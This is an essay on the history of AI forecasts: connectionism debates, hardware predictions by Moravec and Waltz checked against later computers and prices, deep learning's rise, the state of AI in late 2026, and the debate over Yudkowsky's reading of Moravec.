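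Papert and Minsky had tried in *Perceptrons* to study which tasks suit which machine. They found that a small perceptron can easily distinguish triangles from squares, but that only a very large one can determine whether a figure is all in one piece. Papert said that more than half of the book consisted of findings in the perceptron's favour. He blamed the book's reputation partly on AI researchers' habit of passing a single verdict on each type of machine, which led them to treat a careful account of a machine's limits as a reason to abandon it.

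Papert's objection is stronger against connectionism as a theory of the mind than as a way to build intelligent machines. Someone building such a machine can accept much of the objection, because if a single training method produces a good chess player and a good translator, the builder does not need a theory of how chess differs from translation. The objection also had less force against Waltz, who did not expect one learning method to produce a whole mind.

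Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also doubted that there was a universal mechanism, because of earlier disappointments. In *AI*, a column for the trade magazine *Manufacturing Engineering*, Brooks (1988) called neural networks the new fashion. Factory robots had proved useful but had not transformed manufacturing as start-ups had promised. Expert systems had then boomed and were now in decline. He wrote that networks had rarely got beyond computer simulation, yet people were already writing business plans for companies that would apply them.

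The 1980s boom was also the second for neural networks. Brooks recalled a distinguished Stanford professor who had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963 because people would talk to neural networks in English. When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he identified the professor as Bernard Widrow, who later directed the DARPA study, and looked up the original paper. Widrow had connected six artificial neurons, with 102 weights in all, to an IBM computer. About a quarter of the weights did not adjust because of failed solder joints and other faults, but the machine still learned. Widrow planned a version with 1,500 weights and hoped that people would teach such machines "with the language of men" instead of programming them.

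Brooks admitted that he had exaggerated what Widrow claimed. By 2025 people were asking neural networks in English to write programs, so the idea was broadly right. But this took decades of research by thousands of people, and networks with more than a billion times as many weights as Widrow's proposed machine. The example supports Brooks's scepticism about dates better than his scepticism about neural networks.

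In 1988 he described intelligence as a vast collection of simpler processes that researchers would have to work out one by one, and he doubted that it had a single key. He expected a steady flow of practical results over the next "few years and decades". On this view human-level AI would come gradually, and a breakthrough such as backpropagation should not change the expected date much. Since then, researchers have used one general type of network, the transformer, for text, images and speech. This counts against the idea that every ability needs its own mechanism, although people still choose different training data and surrounding software for different uses.

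### Whether networks can think systematically

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionism could not explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, without having to learn to do so separately. They called this basic property of thought systematicity.

A symbolic theory has a simple explanation for why someone who can think one thought can also think another with the same parts rearranged. Each thought is an expression with parts in definite places, and the processes that build one expression can build the other by putting the parts in different places. The theory treats reasoning similarly. A rule for inferring "A" from "A and B" depends only on the form of the expression, so it works whatever A and B are.

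If a network has one unit each for John, loving and Mary, the thoughts that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John activate the same three units, so the network cannot distinguish them. Pinker and Prince had found a similar fault in the past-tense model, which could give two different words the same code. A separate unit for each complete thought would distinguish the thoughts about John and Mary, but nothing would connect the two units, so a network might have one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that connectionism allowed networks that could represent both thoughts and networks that could represent only one, so it did not explain why people who can think one can always think the other.

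Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested that connectionists could answer the objection by using networks to implement a symbol system. Something like this must be possible, they reasoned, because the brain contains neurons. But the symbols would then explain thought, and the network would matter to psychology about as much as a computer's transistors matter to someone studying its software.

In *A brief history of connectionism and its psychological implications* (1992), the psychologist Stephen Walker wrote that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought such arguments had already "seemed conclusive" against the connectionists of twenty or thirty years earlier. Walker agreed that many connectionist ideas were old, but did not think this made them wrong. Earlier writers had speculated about connections in the brain or relied on animal experiments, while the new connectionists could run simulations and see what their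 networks did.

Walker's history also shows what the two sides disagreed about. In the 1890s, William James used connections between nerve cells to explain how one familiar thought leads to another. Edward Thorndike used them to explain behavior without thoughts. He proposed that a cat escaping from a box had learned only a direct link between what it sensed and the movement it had to make, and did not associate the movement with getting out. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept that connections explain how one thought leads to another, but not that they make thoughts unnecessary for explaining behavior, at least in people.

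Paul Smolensky, a member of the *Parallel Distributed Processing* group, defended a position between these two. He held that the real mechanisms of thought operate on units too small to notice by introspection, and that symbols are a useful but approximate description of what those mechanisms do. To answer the point about John and Mary, he needed to show that such units could record who does what. He developed a way to do this with tensor products and published it in full in 1990.

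In a small example, the pattern for John is (1, 2) and the pattern for Mary is (3, 1). The role of the one who loves has the pattern (1, 1), and the role of the one who is loved has the pattern (1, −1). To put a person in a role, one multiplies each number in the person's pattern by each number in the role's pattern. Adding the results for both people gives the representation of the whole thought.

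| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Person who loves | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| Person who is loved | 3, −3, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| Sum | 4, −2, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

The two thoughts now have different patterns, and the network can recover the parts of each. To find who loves in the first thought, it adds the numbers in each pair and halves the results. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, or (1, 2), the pattern for John. To find who is loved, it subtracts the second number in each pair from the first and halves the results, which gives (3, 1), the pattern for Mary. Each of the four numbers in the sum depends on both people, so no unit stands for John alone.

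In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that John and Mary are not parts of such a pattern in the way that words are parts of a written sentence. They argued that the parts can be calculated from the pattern, but that only things that are present can cause anything. They added that a connectionist could still build a network without this arrangement, so systematicity remained unexplained. The first point is less persuasive if a network's later units respond to the pattern exactly as they would to separate parts. The second is harder to answer, because Smolensky had worked out the roles himself. He showed that a network could represent structure, but not that it would learn to do so from examples.

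In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn short commands into sequences of actions, to test whether they would learn to combine familiar words in new ways. Networks that had learned "walk twice" and, separately, "jump" usually failed on "jump twice". This came close to directly confirming what Fodor and Pylyshyn had suspected thirty years earlier.

Lake and Baroni obtained a different result in *Nature* in 2023. They gave people and a network a few examples of an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a colour three times. Both then had to work out new combinations. People were right about 80% of the time, and the network did about as well and made some of the same mistakes. The network was a standard transformer, and its training accounted for the different result. They trained it on a long series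 of small puzzles in which the words kept changing their meanings, so memorising the meanings was useless and it had to learn how to combine the words.

This is good evidence that a network can learn to be systematic without anyone building in symbols or roles. It doesn't show that every network will, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for. They might also say that the training produced a symbol system. The network still failed when a task required longer sequences than it had practised.

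In 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found a similar weakness in much larger models that wrote out their reasoning. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The same procedure works for any number of discs, but three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The models solved small versions and failed completely on large ones, even when the researchers gave them the procedure. Critics objected that some answers would have been longer than the models could write. A person who understood the procedure might also slip somewhere in a thousand moves, so the test doesn't show whether the models failed to understand the procedure or failed to carry it out. Companies have since replaced the models that Shojaee's group tested.

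If Fodor and Pylyshyn were right, progress in training networks would not by itself bring human-level AI closer. Its arrival would depend on when researchers found the right symbol system, and networks would only be another way to run that system. The 2023 result weakens this conclusion considerably, because the network learned to combine words through training.

### Common sense and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had predicted trouble for symbolic AI since the 1960s. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart, an engineer there, gave neural networks a cautious welcome in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They argued that symbolic AI depended on the old philosophical assumption that understanding a subject requires a theory of its basic elements and the rules that relate them. Physics has such a theory, but they doubted that everyday life does.

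The Dreyfuses' example of common sense was what a child knows about liquids and solids. When researchers tried to write this down as facts and principles, they either needed more common sense to interpret what they had written or ended up with formulas too complicated to be in a child's head. The Dreyfuses suggested that the child has no principles, but after several years of playing with water and sand recognises typical situations and knows how to respond. If common sense is a skill like this, neither the few hundred thousand facts that Minsky had hoped to catalogue nor the million frames that Lenat wanted for Cyc would capture it.

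The Dreyfuses made a similar point about microworlds, the small artificial settings in which researchers at MIT had tested programs around 1970. In the best known, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU obeyed typed commands about a set of blocks. The researchers hoped to make such worlds gradually more realistic and then join them together. But the Dreyfuses argued that the world of business or the theatre makes sense only to someone who already shares ordinary human concerns, so nobody could build everyday understanding from specialised pieces. Winograd himself had lost faith in the approach and was teaching the philosophy of Martin Heidegger to computer science students.

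Networks did not depend on having a theory of their subject, and to the Dreyfuses the family-tree network of 1986 suggested that something could behave intelligently without containing one. Some of its hidden units corresponded roughly to a person's generation or nationality, but most had no interpretation that people would recognise. From some starting weights, the network seemed to learn the relationships without obviously using such features. Even when people could say what a unit detected, it might detect something else after the network learned one more fact. This could frustrate people who wanted to understand the network.

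They nevertheless doubted that networks would generalise as people do. The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8, if each number doubles, or with 7, if the steps grow by one. Both answers fit the examples, and people choose between them because they share a sense of what is reasonable. When a network gives an unexpected answer, one can say equally well that it failed to generalise or that it was following a different rule all along.

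Designers could restrict the rules a network was able to learn, as Le Cun's group did with its digit network. With enough examples, such a network would learn the rule the designer intended. The Dreyfuses accepted this for toy problems, but argued that in everyday life people adjust their idea of a reasonable answer to the situation. A network limited in advance to one kind of answer could not do this, so it would be relying on the designer's common sense.

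They concluded that a network might need the size, structure and initial connections of a human brain to share people's sense of what is appropriate. To learn from its own experience, it would also need human desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that could move and be injured. Waltz and Moravec might have accepted part of this, since both wanted machines that sensed the world and acted in it. But Waltz expected such machines to seem alien, and did not think they needed human emotions.

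The Dreyfuses had good reason to claim that networks might follow a different rule all along. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed image-recognition networks a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. People called it a cat, while the networks tended to call it an elephant. The 2025 experiment with Spanish verbs found a similar difference between transformers and people.

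The evidence that machines need a body is much weaker. When Geirhos's group trained a network on pictures with misleading textures, the network began to rely on shape, as people do. Changing the training examples brought its judgments closer to people's without giving it a body or desires. Language models have also learned to answer many everyday questions mainly from text, which the Dreyfuses' argument gave no reason to expect. Machines may still need bodies for skills that people seldom describe in writing, such as handling unfamiliar objects.

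Connectionists admitted their networks were poor at solving problems step by step, but were confident of eventually fixing this. The Dreyfuses had heard similar promises in the 1960s, when symbolic researchers admitted their programs were poor at perception. The Dreyfuses wrote that neural networks might be getting "a deserved chance to fail", and that both approaches "still have a very long way to go." They were more hopeful about networks than about rules, but expected human-level AI to require something like a whole person living in a human culture. If so, matching the brain's hardware by 2017, as Waltz expected, would have left most of the work undone.

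## How the forecasts compare with what happened

The hardware forecasts are the easiest to check, because each gave a price, a year and an amount of computing power. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 computer to do so by 2030. Waltz expected $20 million to buy the processing power of a brain in 2012 and its memory in 2017.

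### Ten trillion operations a second

Since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest computers twice a year by how many arithmetic operations per second they perform on Linpack, a test that involves solving a large set of linear equations. Moravec measured speed differently, so Linpack is only an approximate check on his forecast. But at his assumed rate of improvement, a twofold error in converting between the two measures would shift a date by only two years.

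Japan's Earth Simulator, a climate-modelling machine, was the first to pass 10 trillion on this test. It reached 35.86 trillion in June 2002, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*, but it cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Virginia Tech's System X, a cluster of 1,100 Apple desktop computers, was the first to pass 10 trillion for less than $10 million. TOP500 (2003) listed it at 10.28 trillion in November 2003, and Moravec, whose forecast had allowed until 2010, put its cost at about $6 million.

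In his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, imagines a 1988 debate with Moravec. In a footnote to Moravec's forecast of 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010, Yudkowsky writes that Moravec "just about nailed this part" and that the actual year was 2008.

The TOP500 lists contradict the footnote. ASCI White, the leading machine before the Earth Simulator, already had a theoretical peak of 12.3 trillion operations a second, although TOP500's *November 2002* (2002) gives its measured speed as 7.2 trillion. By November 2004, nine of the ten fastest computers exceeded 10 trillion, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2004). Yudkowsky may have confused the 10 trillion milestone with one a hundred times higher. TOP500's *June 2008* (2008) reported that IBM's Roadrunner had reached 1.026 quadrillion.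 The correct year for 10 trillion is 2002 for a machine at any price and 2003 for one within Moravec's price. The mistake doesn't affect the essay's argument that a date for hardware does not give a date for intelligence.

The $1,000 computer arrived between 2017 and 2020. In August 2017 the chip maker AMD launched a graphics card, the Radeon RX Vega 56, at $399, according to Smith's *Radeon RX Vega Unveiled* (2017). Wccftech's *AMD launches Radeon RX Vega 56 available on Amazon* lists its speed as 10.5 trillion operations a second and its actual American price as $499, which left about $500 for the rest of a computer. In November 2020 Sony began selling a complete machine, the PlayStation 5 games console, for less than $1,000. Sony Interactive Entertainment's *PlayStation 5 Launches this November at $399 for PS5 Digital Edition* (2020) lists its speed as 10.3 trillion operations a second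 and its price as $399.99, or $499.99 with a disc drive.

| Date | Machine | Trillion operations a second | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator | 35.86, measured | hundreds of millions of dollars |
| November 2003 | System X | 10.28, measured | about $6 million |
| August 2017 | Radeon RX Vega 56 | 10.5, theoretical peak | $399 to $499 for the card alone |
| November 2020 | PlayStation 5 | 10.3, theoretical peak | $399.99 or $499.99 |

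The last two figures are theoretical peaks, which real programs seldom reach, and they are for less precise arithmetic than Linpack requires. Measured by Linpack, the $1,000 computer would come later. The lower precision matters little for neural networks, since Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that NETtalk needed only about 4 bits per weight.

System X cost about $584,000 for each trillion operations a second, and the more expensive console cost about $49, a 12,000-fold fall in 17 years. Even if the looser measure accounts for a factor of ten, the price halved about every 20 months, somewhat faster than the two years Moravec had assumed. In 1998 he raised his estimate of the brain's capacity to 100 trillion operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that by about 2030. Meeting that forecast requires the price of computing to fall another fivefold from the console's 2020 level,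 which would happen in time even if the price halved only every four years.

Solomonoff's hardware forecast also turned out too cautious, despite a poor starting point. He thought $10 million might buy a brain's worth of computing in 1985. According to HumanProgress' *Vastly Cheaper Computation*, a billion operations a second cost $18.7 million in 1984. At that rate, the 10 trillion that Moravec estimated for the brain would have cost $187 billion, nearly 19,000 times Solomonoff's figure. But Solomonoff expected prices to halve only every four years, which would bring a brain's worth down to $10,000 by 2025. The console cost a twentieth of that in 2020.

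### Waltz's $20 million machine

Waltz set a higher target than Moravec, 7.2 × 10¹⁹ bits a second, and his date of 2012 can be checked against Titan, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Titan led the list that November with 17.59 quadrillion operations a second, according to TOP500's *November 2012* (2012). The news report *'World's Fastest Supercomputer' Crowned in US* put its price at $100 million. If a fifth of the money would have bought a fifth of the speed, $20 million bought

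17.59 × 10¹⁵ × 20/100 = 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

Linpack uses 64-bit numbers. Counting 64 bits for each operation gives

3.5 × 10¹⁵ × 64 = 2.25 × 10¹⁷ bits a second

This is too slow by a factor of about 320. Waltz did not explain how he counted bits, and including each operation's two input numbers would reduce the shortfall to a factor of about 107. Schwartz's original estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second needs no conversion and gives a shortfall of about 280 times.

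By the first method, the speed that $20 million could buy had risen by a factor of about 12,500 since 1988, while Waltz needed a factor of four million. It had doubled every 21 months instead of every year. His mistake was to extrapolate a government programme's goal over more than two decades. Graphics processors later closed most of the gap. In 2020, $20 million would have bought 40,000 PlayStation 5 consoles. These would have been separate machines rather than one computer, but their combined peak speed of about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ bits a second is within a factor of six of the target.

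Waltz's memory forecast was closer. The target of 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes is 40 million gigabytes, so a budget of $20 million allows 50 cents per gigabyte. In January 2017, 4 gigabytes of working memory cost about $20, or $5 per gigabyte, according to Woodbury (2017). Disks cost about 2 cents per gigabyte that spring, according to Mearian (2017), in *CW@50*.

| | Working memory | Disk |
|---|---|---|
| Price per gigabyte, 2017 | $5 | $0.02 |
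| Cost of 40 million gigabytes | $200 million | $800,000 |
| Share of the target that $20 million buys | one tenth | 25 times the target |

The working-memory price is a single figure from a personal blog, but even if it is off by a factor of two, Waltz missed the target by a factor of five to twenty. The disk price is more reliable. HumanProgress's example from late 2018, an 8-terabyte disk for $199.27, works out to 2.5 cents per gigabyte. Waltz correctly predicted in a footnote that disks would be cheap enough well before 2017. But disks are too slow to replace working memory here, because in Schwartz's model the brain uses the state of every synapse about 100 times a second.

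Waltz had extended a 35-year trend in which memory became ten times cheaper every five years. The price actually fell from $500,000 per gigabyte in 1988 to $5 in 2017, or tenfold about every 5.8 years. This small difference, compounded over three decades, accounts for the tenfold miss. At the slower rate, working memory would have reached 50 cents per gigabyte around 2023. Prices have since risen. Battle Penguin's undated blog post *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* found that consumers were again paying 2009 prices per gigabyte, and attributed this to the rapid construction of data centres.

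Waltz also budgeted the full $20 million twice, once for processors and once for memory, whereas actual buyers have to divide their money between the two. Titan had just over 700 terabytes of memory, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2012*, and a fifth of that is less than 1/280 of Waltz's target.

### Why neural networks stalled and then succeeded

By the late 1990s banks were reading cheques with successors of LeCun's digit networks, but most researchers in machine learning had turned to other methods. One of the most popular was the support vector machine, which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, also at Bell Laboratories, published in 1995. In its basic form it looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes of examples. Its training can't get stuck in a local minimum, and it worked well with the few thousand examples that researchers usually had.

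Networks with many layers were hard to train because of how backpropagation calculates a hidden unit's error term. Each layer multiplies the error terms from above by o(1 − o), where o is a unit's output, and this factor is never more than 0.25. After ten layers, these factors alone shrink an error term to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size. Large weights can offset this, but then the error terms may grow too large. The lowest layers therefore often learned almost nothing. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's, analysed this problem in his 1991 thesis.

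Hinton and two colleagues revived interest in deep networks in 2006 with a way to train them one layer at a time before using backpropagation on the whole network. The decisive result came in 2012, in an image-recognition contest. Contestants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, drawn from the millions that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had collected from the internet. A network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

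The network, which became known as AlexNet, used shared weights, as LeCun's digit networks had. It had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as the first digit network, and was trained on about 165 times as many images. Krizhevsky and his colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve in the hidden units with a simpler function that outputs zero for a negative total and the total itself for a positive one. Its slope is 1 for any active unit, so the function no longer shrinks the error terms at each layer. They also switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step, so that the network could not depend too heavily on particular combinations of units.

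Training AlexNet took five to six days on two video-game graphics cards. A graphics processor applies the same instructions to many numbers at once, much as the Connection Machine did. Waltz had expected mass production to make parallel processors cheap, and it did, though gamers first created the market. AlexNet needed both the clever design of the digit networks and a far larger size.

Later designs let researchers train even larger networks. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft added connections that skip over layers, which let error signals reach the lowest layers of a 152-layer network. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, in which each position in a text can draw information directly from other positions. The transformer can process all the words of a training passage in parallel, which suits graphics processors. Training on text also meant that people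 didn't have to label examples, because the next word in a passage serves as the target for the words before it.

Developers still train leading models by backpropagation in 2026. Many models later go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and receive rewards for success. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes such runs for the company's newest models. The reward replaces the target, but backpropagation still calculates how to change each weight. Reinforcement learning of this kind partly answers Waltz's problem of delayed rewards. OpenAI and its main competitors do not publish their full methods, so the use of backpropagation in their newest models is an inference. The inference is safe because companies that do publish, such as DeepSeek, describe procedures that need a slope for every weight, and nobody has reported training a model of this size from scratch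 in any other way.

### The cost of training

The hardware forecasts estimated when a computer would run as fast as a brain, but not how much computation it would take to train a network to do anything useful. Training has turned out to require a very large amount of computation, in addition to what is needed to run the network.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a convenient example because OpenAI published its size. It has 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running such a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. Training takes about six, since the backward pass has to calculate both the error terms and the slopes. The totals are

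running: 2 × 175 billion = 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token

training: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Moravec put the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations a second. A computer of that speed could in principle run GPT-3 at about 28 tokens a second, several times as fast as people talk, but would need about 1,000 years to train it. The PlayStation 5 is that fast, but it has only 16 gigabytes of memory, and GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

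Waltz came closest to allowing for the computation needed for training, because he thought a machine with the right hardware might need twenty years to learn. In twenty years, a computer running at Schwartz's 10¹⁸ operations a second would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, or 2,000 times what GPT-3's training took. At Moravec's speed, it would perform only a fiftieth of what that training took. Moravec's low estimate of the brain's speed was therefore a reasonably good guide to running a model but a poor guide to training one.

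Training costs also weaken Moravec's argument that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they were cheap. A company trains a model once and then runs many copies, so millions of users share the cost. Waltz foresaw the copying but did not discuss what it would mean for budgets. In 1974 Moravec assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, but by the end of that decade he no longer expected one. Companies eventually spent much more. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports one year of planned investment by four companies, which exceeds the whole cost of Apollo even after inflation. Much of that money is for AI data centres.

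### AI in late 2026

The strongest systems now solve problems that their designers did not individually prepare them for. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing long sessions. The best score in March had been about 0.5%. QbitAI reported that the same model solved 97.6% of a set of very difficult mathematics problems (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026).

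These systems do less well at open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results in both cases. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention on over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed.

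Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as human-level AI. OpenAI's model did almost perfectly in one of the two tests on ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that the model had general intelligence. Gary Marcus disputes that it does, according to *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives a median expert date of 2050 for such AI, assuming it arrives this century. Its demanding definition requires a machine to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. By the looser standard of doing roughly what a person can do intellectually, the strongest systems qualify for many tasks, but their unreliability on long projects is a good reason to doubt that they qualify overall.

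LeCun, who helped make backpropagation practical, believes language models are not a viable path to human intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026). He still favours neural networks over symbolic AI, but wants them to learn from video and other sensory data to predict how the world will change. His position resembles Waltz's belief that deep understanding requires perception as well as books. LeCun's view would be much harder to defend if language models came to do long, unfamiliar projects reliably.

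Some of the dated forecasts can be judged without settling the definition. Solomonoff's Milestone D was a computer that can read and use almost any English text. Language models reached it, or came very close, in the early 2020s, slightly later than his more likely range but well inside the full one. Milestone C was a machine that can usefully work on improving itself. Anthropic's claim that Claude leads a quarter of the work of building its next AI models would meet it if true, although the company used its own models to make the assessment (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, September 2026). Solomonoff had expected a general theory of problem solving to come first, but none has appeared, and engineers got these results from a training method whose success they still cannot fully explain.

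Kurzweil's test was typed conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a human persona. GPT-4.5 thus passed a short version of the Turing test, but expert judges with several hours might be better at identifying the machine.

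Lenat and Feigenbaum also predicted that machines would learn by reading, but only after people had entered enough common sense by hand. Language models learned from text without that first phase. They needed far more text than any person reads in a lifetime, which suggests that Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that reading without prior knowledge is inefficient, but wrong that it couldn't work.

### Waltz's hybrid and computer-checked proofs

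Waltz expected near-term systems to be hybrids, in which an associative memory proposes a conclusion and a conventional program checks it. Some current systems for mathematics divide the work similarly. A neural network writes a proof in the formal language Lean, and the Lean program checks each step by fixed logical rules, rejecting the proof if any step fails. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that many of the papers came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors.

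Waltz did not write about proof checkers, so this comparison is made in hindsight, and it is only partly apt. The memory he described found similar past cases, while a language model composes a new argument from what it has learned. His checker would have to determine whether the differences between two cases mattered, which requires knowledge of medicine or whatever the subject is. Lean needs only the rules of logic and the definitions and results that people or programs have already entered. But it can't check whether a formal statement expresses what a mathematician meant, and most human work has no equivalent of a formal proof. The part of Waltz's forecast that has held up is the use of a symbolic system to check what a learned system proposes.

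### The forecasts and their results

A forecast cannot have failed until its date has passed. The table therefore separates predicted dates from judgments about method where one has held up better than the other.

| Forecaster | Approach favoured | Date given | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat and Feigenbaum | Hand-written knowledge, then learning by reading | About 2004 to 2007, possibly before 2000 | Missed; Cyc never learned mostly for itself, and other systems learned from text without the hand-entry phase |
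| Feigenbaum and McCorduck, on Japan's project | Logic and expert knowledge | Conversing, learning computers for the 1990s | Missed; the project produced fast logic machines |
| McCarthy | Logic and common-sense facts | Five to 500 years | Range too wide to test; right to doubt Japan's schedule |
| Solomonoff | General theory of problem solving | Near-human ability in several fields most likely between 1995 and 2023, at the latest 2048 | Arguably reached soon after the likelier range, but without the theory |
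| Moravec | Cheap computing and robots that sense and move | Human equivalence in 2028; robots with human intelligence common by 2038 | Hardware arrived early; the dates for intelligence have not passed, and such robots are not yet common |
| Kurzweil | Hardware trends and several methods, including networks | Turing test between 2020 and 2070, later narrowed to 2029 | Short versions passed by 2025; stricter ones open |
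| Waltz | Learning from examples, with logic as a check | Hardware in 2012 and 2017; human-level AI probably well after 2017 | Processing about 100 to 320 times short in 2012, working memory about ten times short in 2017; right about learning |
| DARPA study panels | Networks in a niche beside symbolic AI | None | Wrong; networks became the main approach |
| Minsky and Papert | Different mechanisms for different tasks | None | Wrong that networks would scale badly; right that nobody then had a theory to show otherwise |
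| Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus | Networks, probably with a humanlike body and needs | None | Language models acquired much everyday knowledge without a body; whether human-level AI needs one is still open |

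## What later writers concluded from these forecasts

Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* mainly argues against basing AI forecasts on the brain. It opens with an imagined 1988 debate in which a fictional Moravec projects strong (human-level) AI for "2010 or thereabouts" (MIRI, 2021).

Yudkowsky objects that the amount of computing AI needs falls as researchers learn better algorithms. The date AI arrives therefore depends on the growth of knowledge as well as the growth of computing, and on how much computing a given gain in knowledge saves. Nobody in 1988 could forecast the growth of knowledge or knew how much computing it would save.

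If Moravec's estimate of the brain is right, some algorithm can produce human-level intelligence with 10 trillion operations a second, but researchers might first find a less efficient one, or a more efficient one. At Moravec's assumed rate of one doubling of computing power every two years, an algorithm a thousand times less efficient than the brain's would delay human-level AI by 20 years, and one a thousand times more efficient would bring it forward by 20. Yudkowsky compares the method to predicting AI from electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts had no bearing on when AI would arrive. The comparison is a little unfair, because extra computing, unlike extra watts, often improves a program.

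Yudkowsky, who published the dialogue in December 2021, had once relied on hardware trends himself. AI Impacts lists a 1996 essay in which he calculated that a singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, would come in 2021.

### The year Moravec predicted

Readers objected in the comments that Moravec had not predicted 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called the dialogue uncharitable and probably based on a misreading. He traced the date to the sentence in *Mind Children* about a $10 million supercomputer. Others proposed different dates:

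| Reader | What Moravec forecast | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Strong AI in about 2010 | Probably the supercomputer sentence |
| Christiano | Large effects from AI between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins | The dates for the supercomputer and the personal computer |
| A comment that Daniel Kokotajlo passed on | Human-level machines by 2028 | The heading "Human equivalence in 40 years" |
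| Kokotajlo, after skimming the book | Equivalent hardware in a personal computer in 40 years, and machines ahead in every important way within 50 | The text around that heading |
| Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist | Human-level computing for $1,000 in the 2020s, with no fixed date for AI | Apparently the 1998 essay |

Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised a failing argument between 1988 and 1998. This is a fair answer to Gwern, but not to Christiano or Kokotajlo, who both quoted the 1988 book. In one of the passages Kokotajlo quoted, Moravec describes a robot that works alongside people "in half a century", reasons far better than a person, and perceives and moves about as well as one. The best reading is therefore that Moravec expected affordable hardware by about 2028 and humanlike robots by about 2038. His hardware estimate is compatible with a strong AI on a 2010 supercomputer,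 but he does not predict one in any of the passages that the readers quoted.

His later statements fit this reading. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said robots as smart as people were possible by 2040. In 2009 he expected AI to rival human intelligence well before 2050. His forecast failed long ago on the 2010 reading, but it is too early to judge on the better one.

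### Hardware or ideas

Correcting the date does not answer Yudkowsky's argument that hardware trends are a poor guide. Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, gave the most detailed reply. He said AI progress depends on computing, human research and time. Over the history of the field, computing had grown by many factors of ten and human research by only a few. He also thought that hardware had contributed more than human research, partly because faster machines let researchers run more experiments and find algorithms that would have been useless on slower ones. He concluded that a forecaster should use all the inputs but give computing the most attention because it changes most.

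Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, answered that algorithms can improve a great deal even if the number of researchers stays the same. She asked whether any computer, however large, would let support vector machines compete with modern image recognition, or let chatbots like ELIZA, a 1960s program that answered by rephrasing what people typed, compete with GPT-3.

The program Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Christiano estimated that a modern program could have won it with about one-fiftieth of the computing, and that modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than a thousand. By this measure, hardware contributed more. Software looks much more important if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because the old programs gain little from modern hardware.

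Mark Xu, another commenter, proposed a model that accounts for both results. In his model, extra computing improves each algorithm within a certain range, beyond which the gains shrink quickly. Old and new algorithms may perform similarly on small computers, but the new one matters because it can keep improving on computers too large for the old one to use well.

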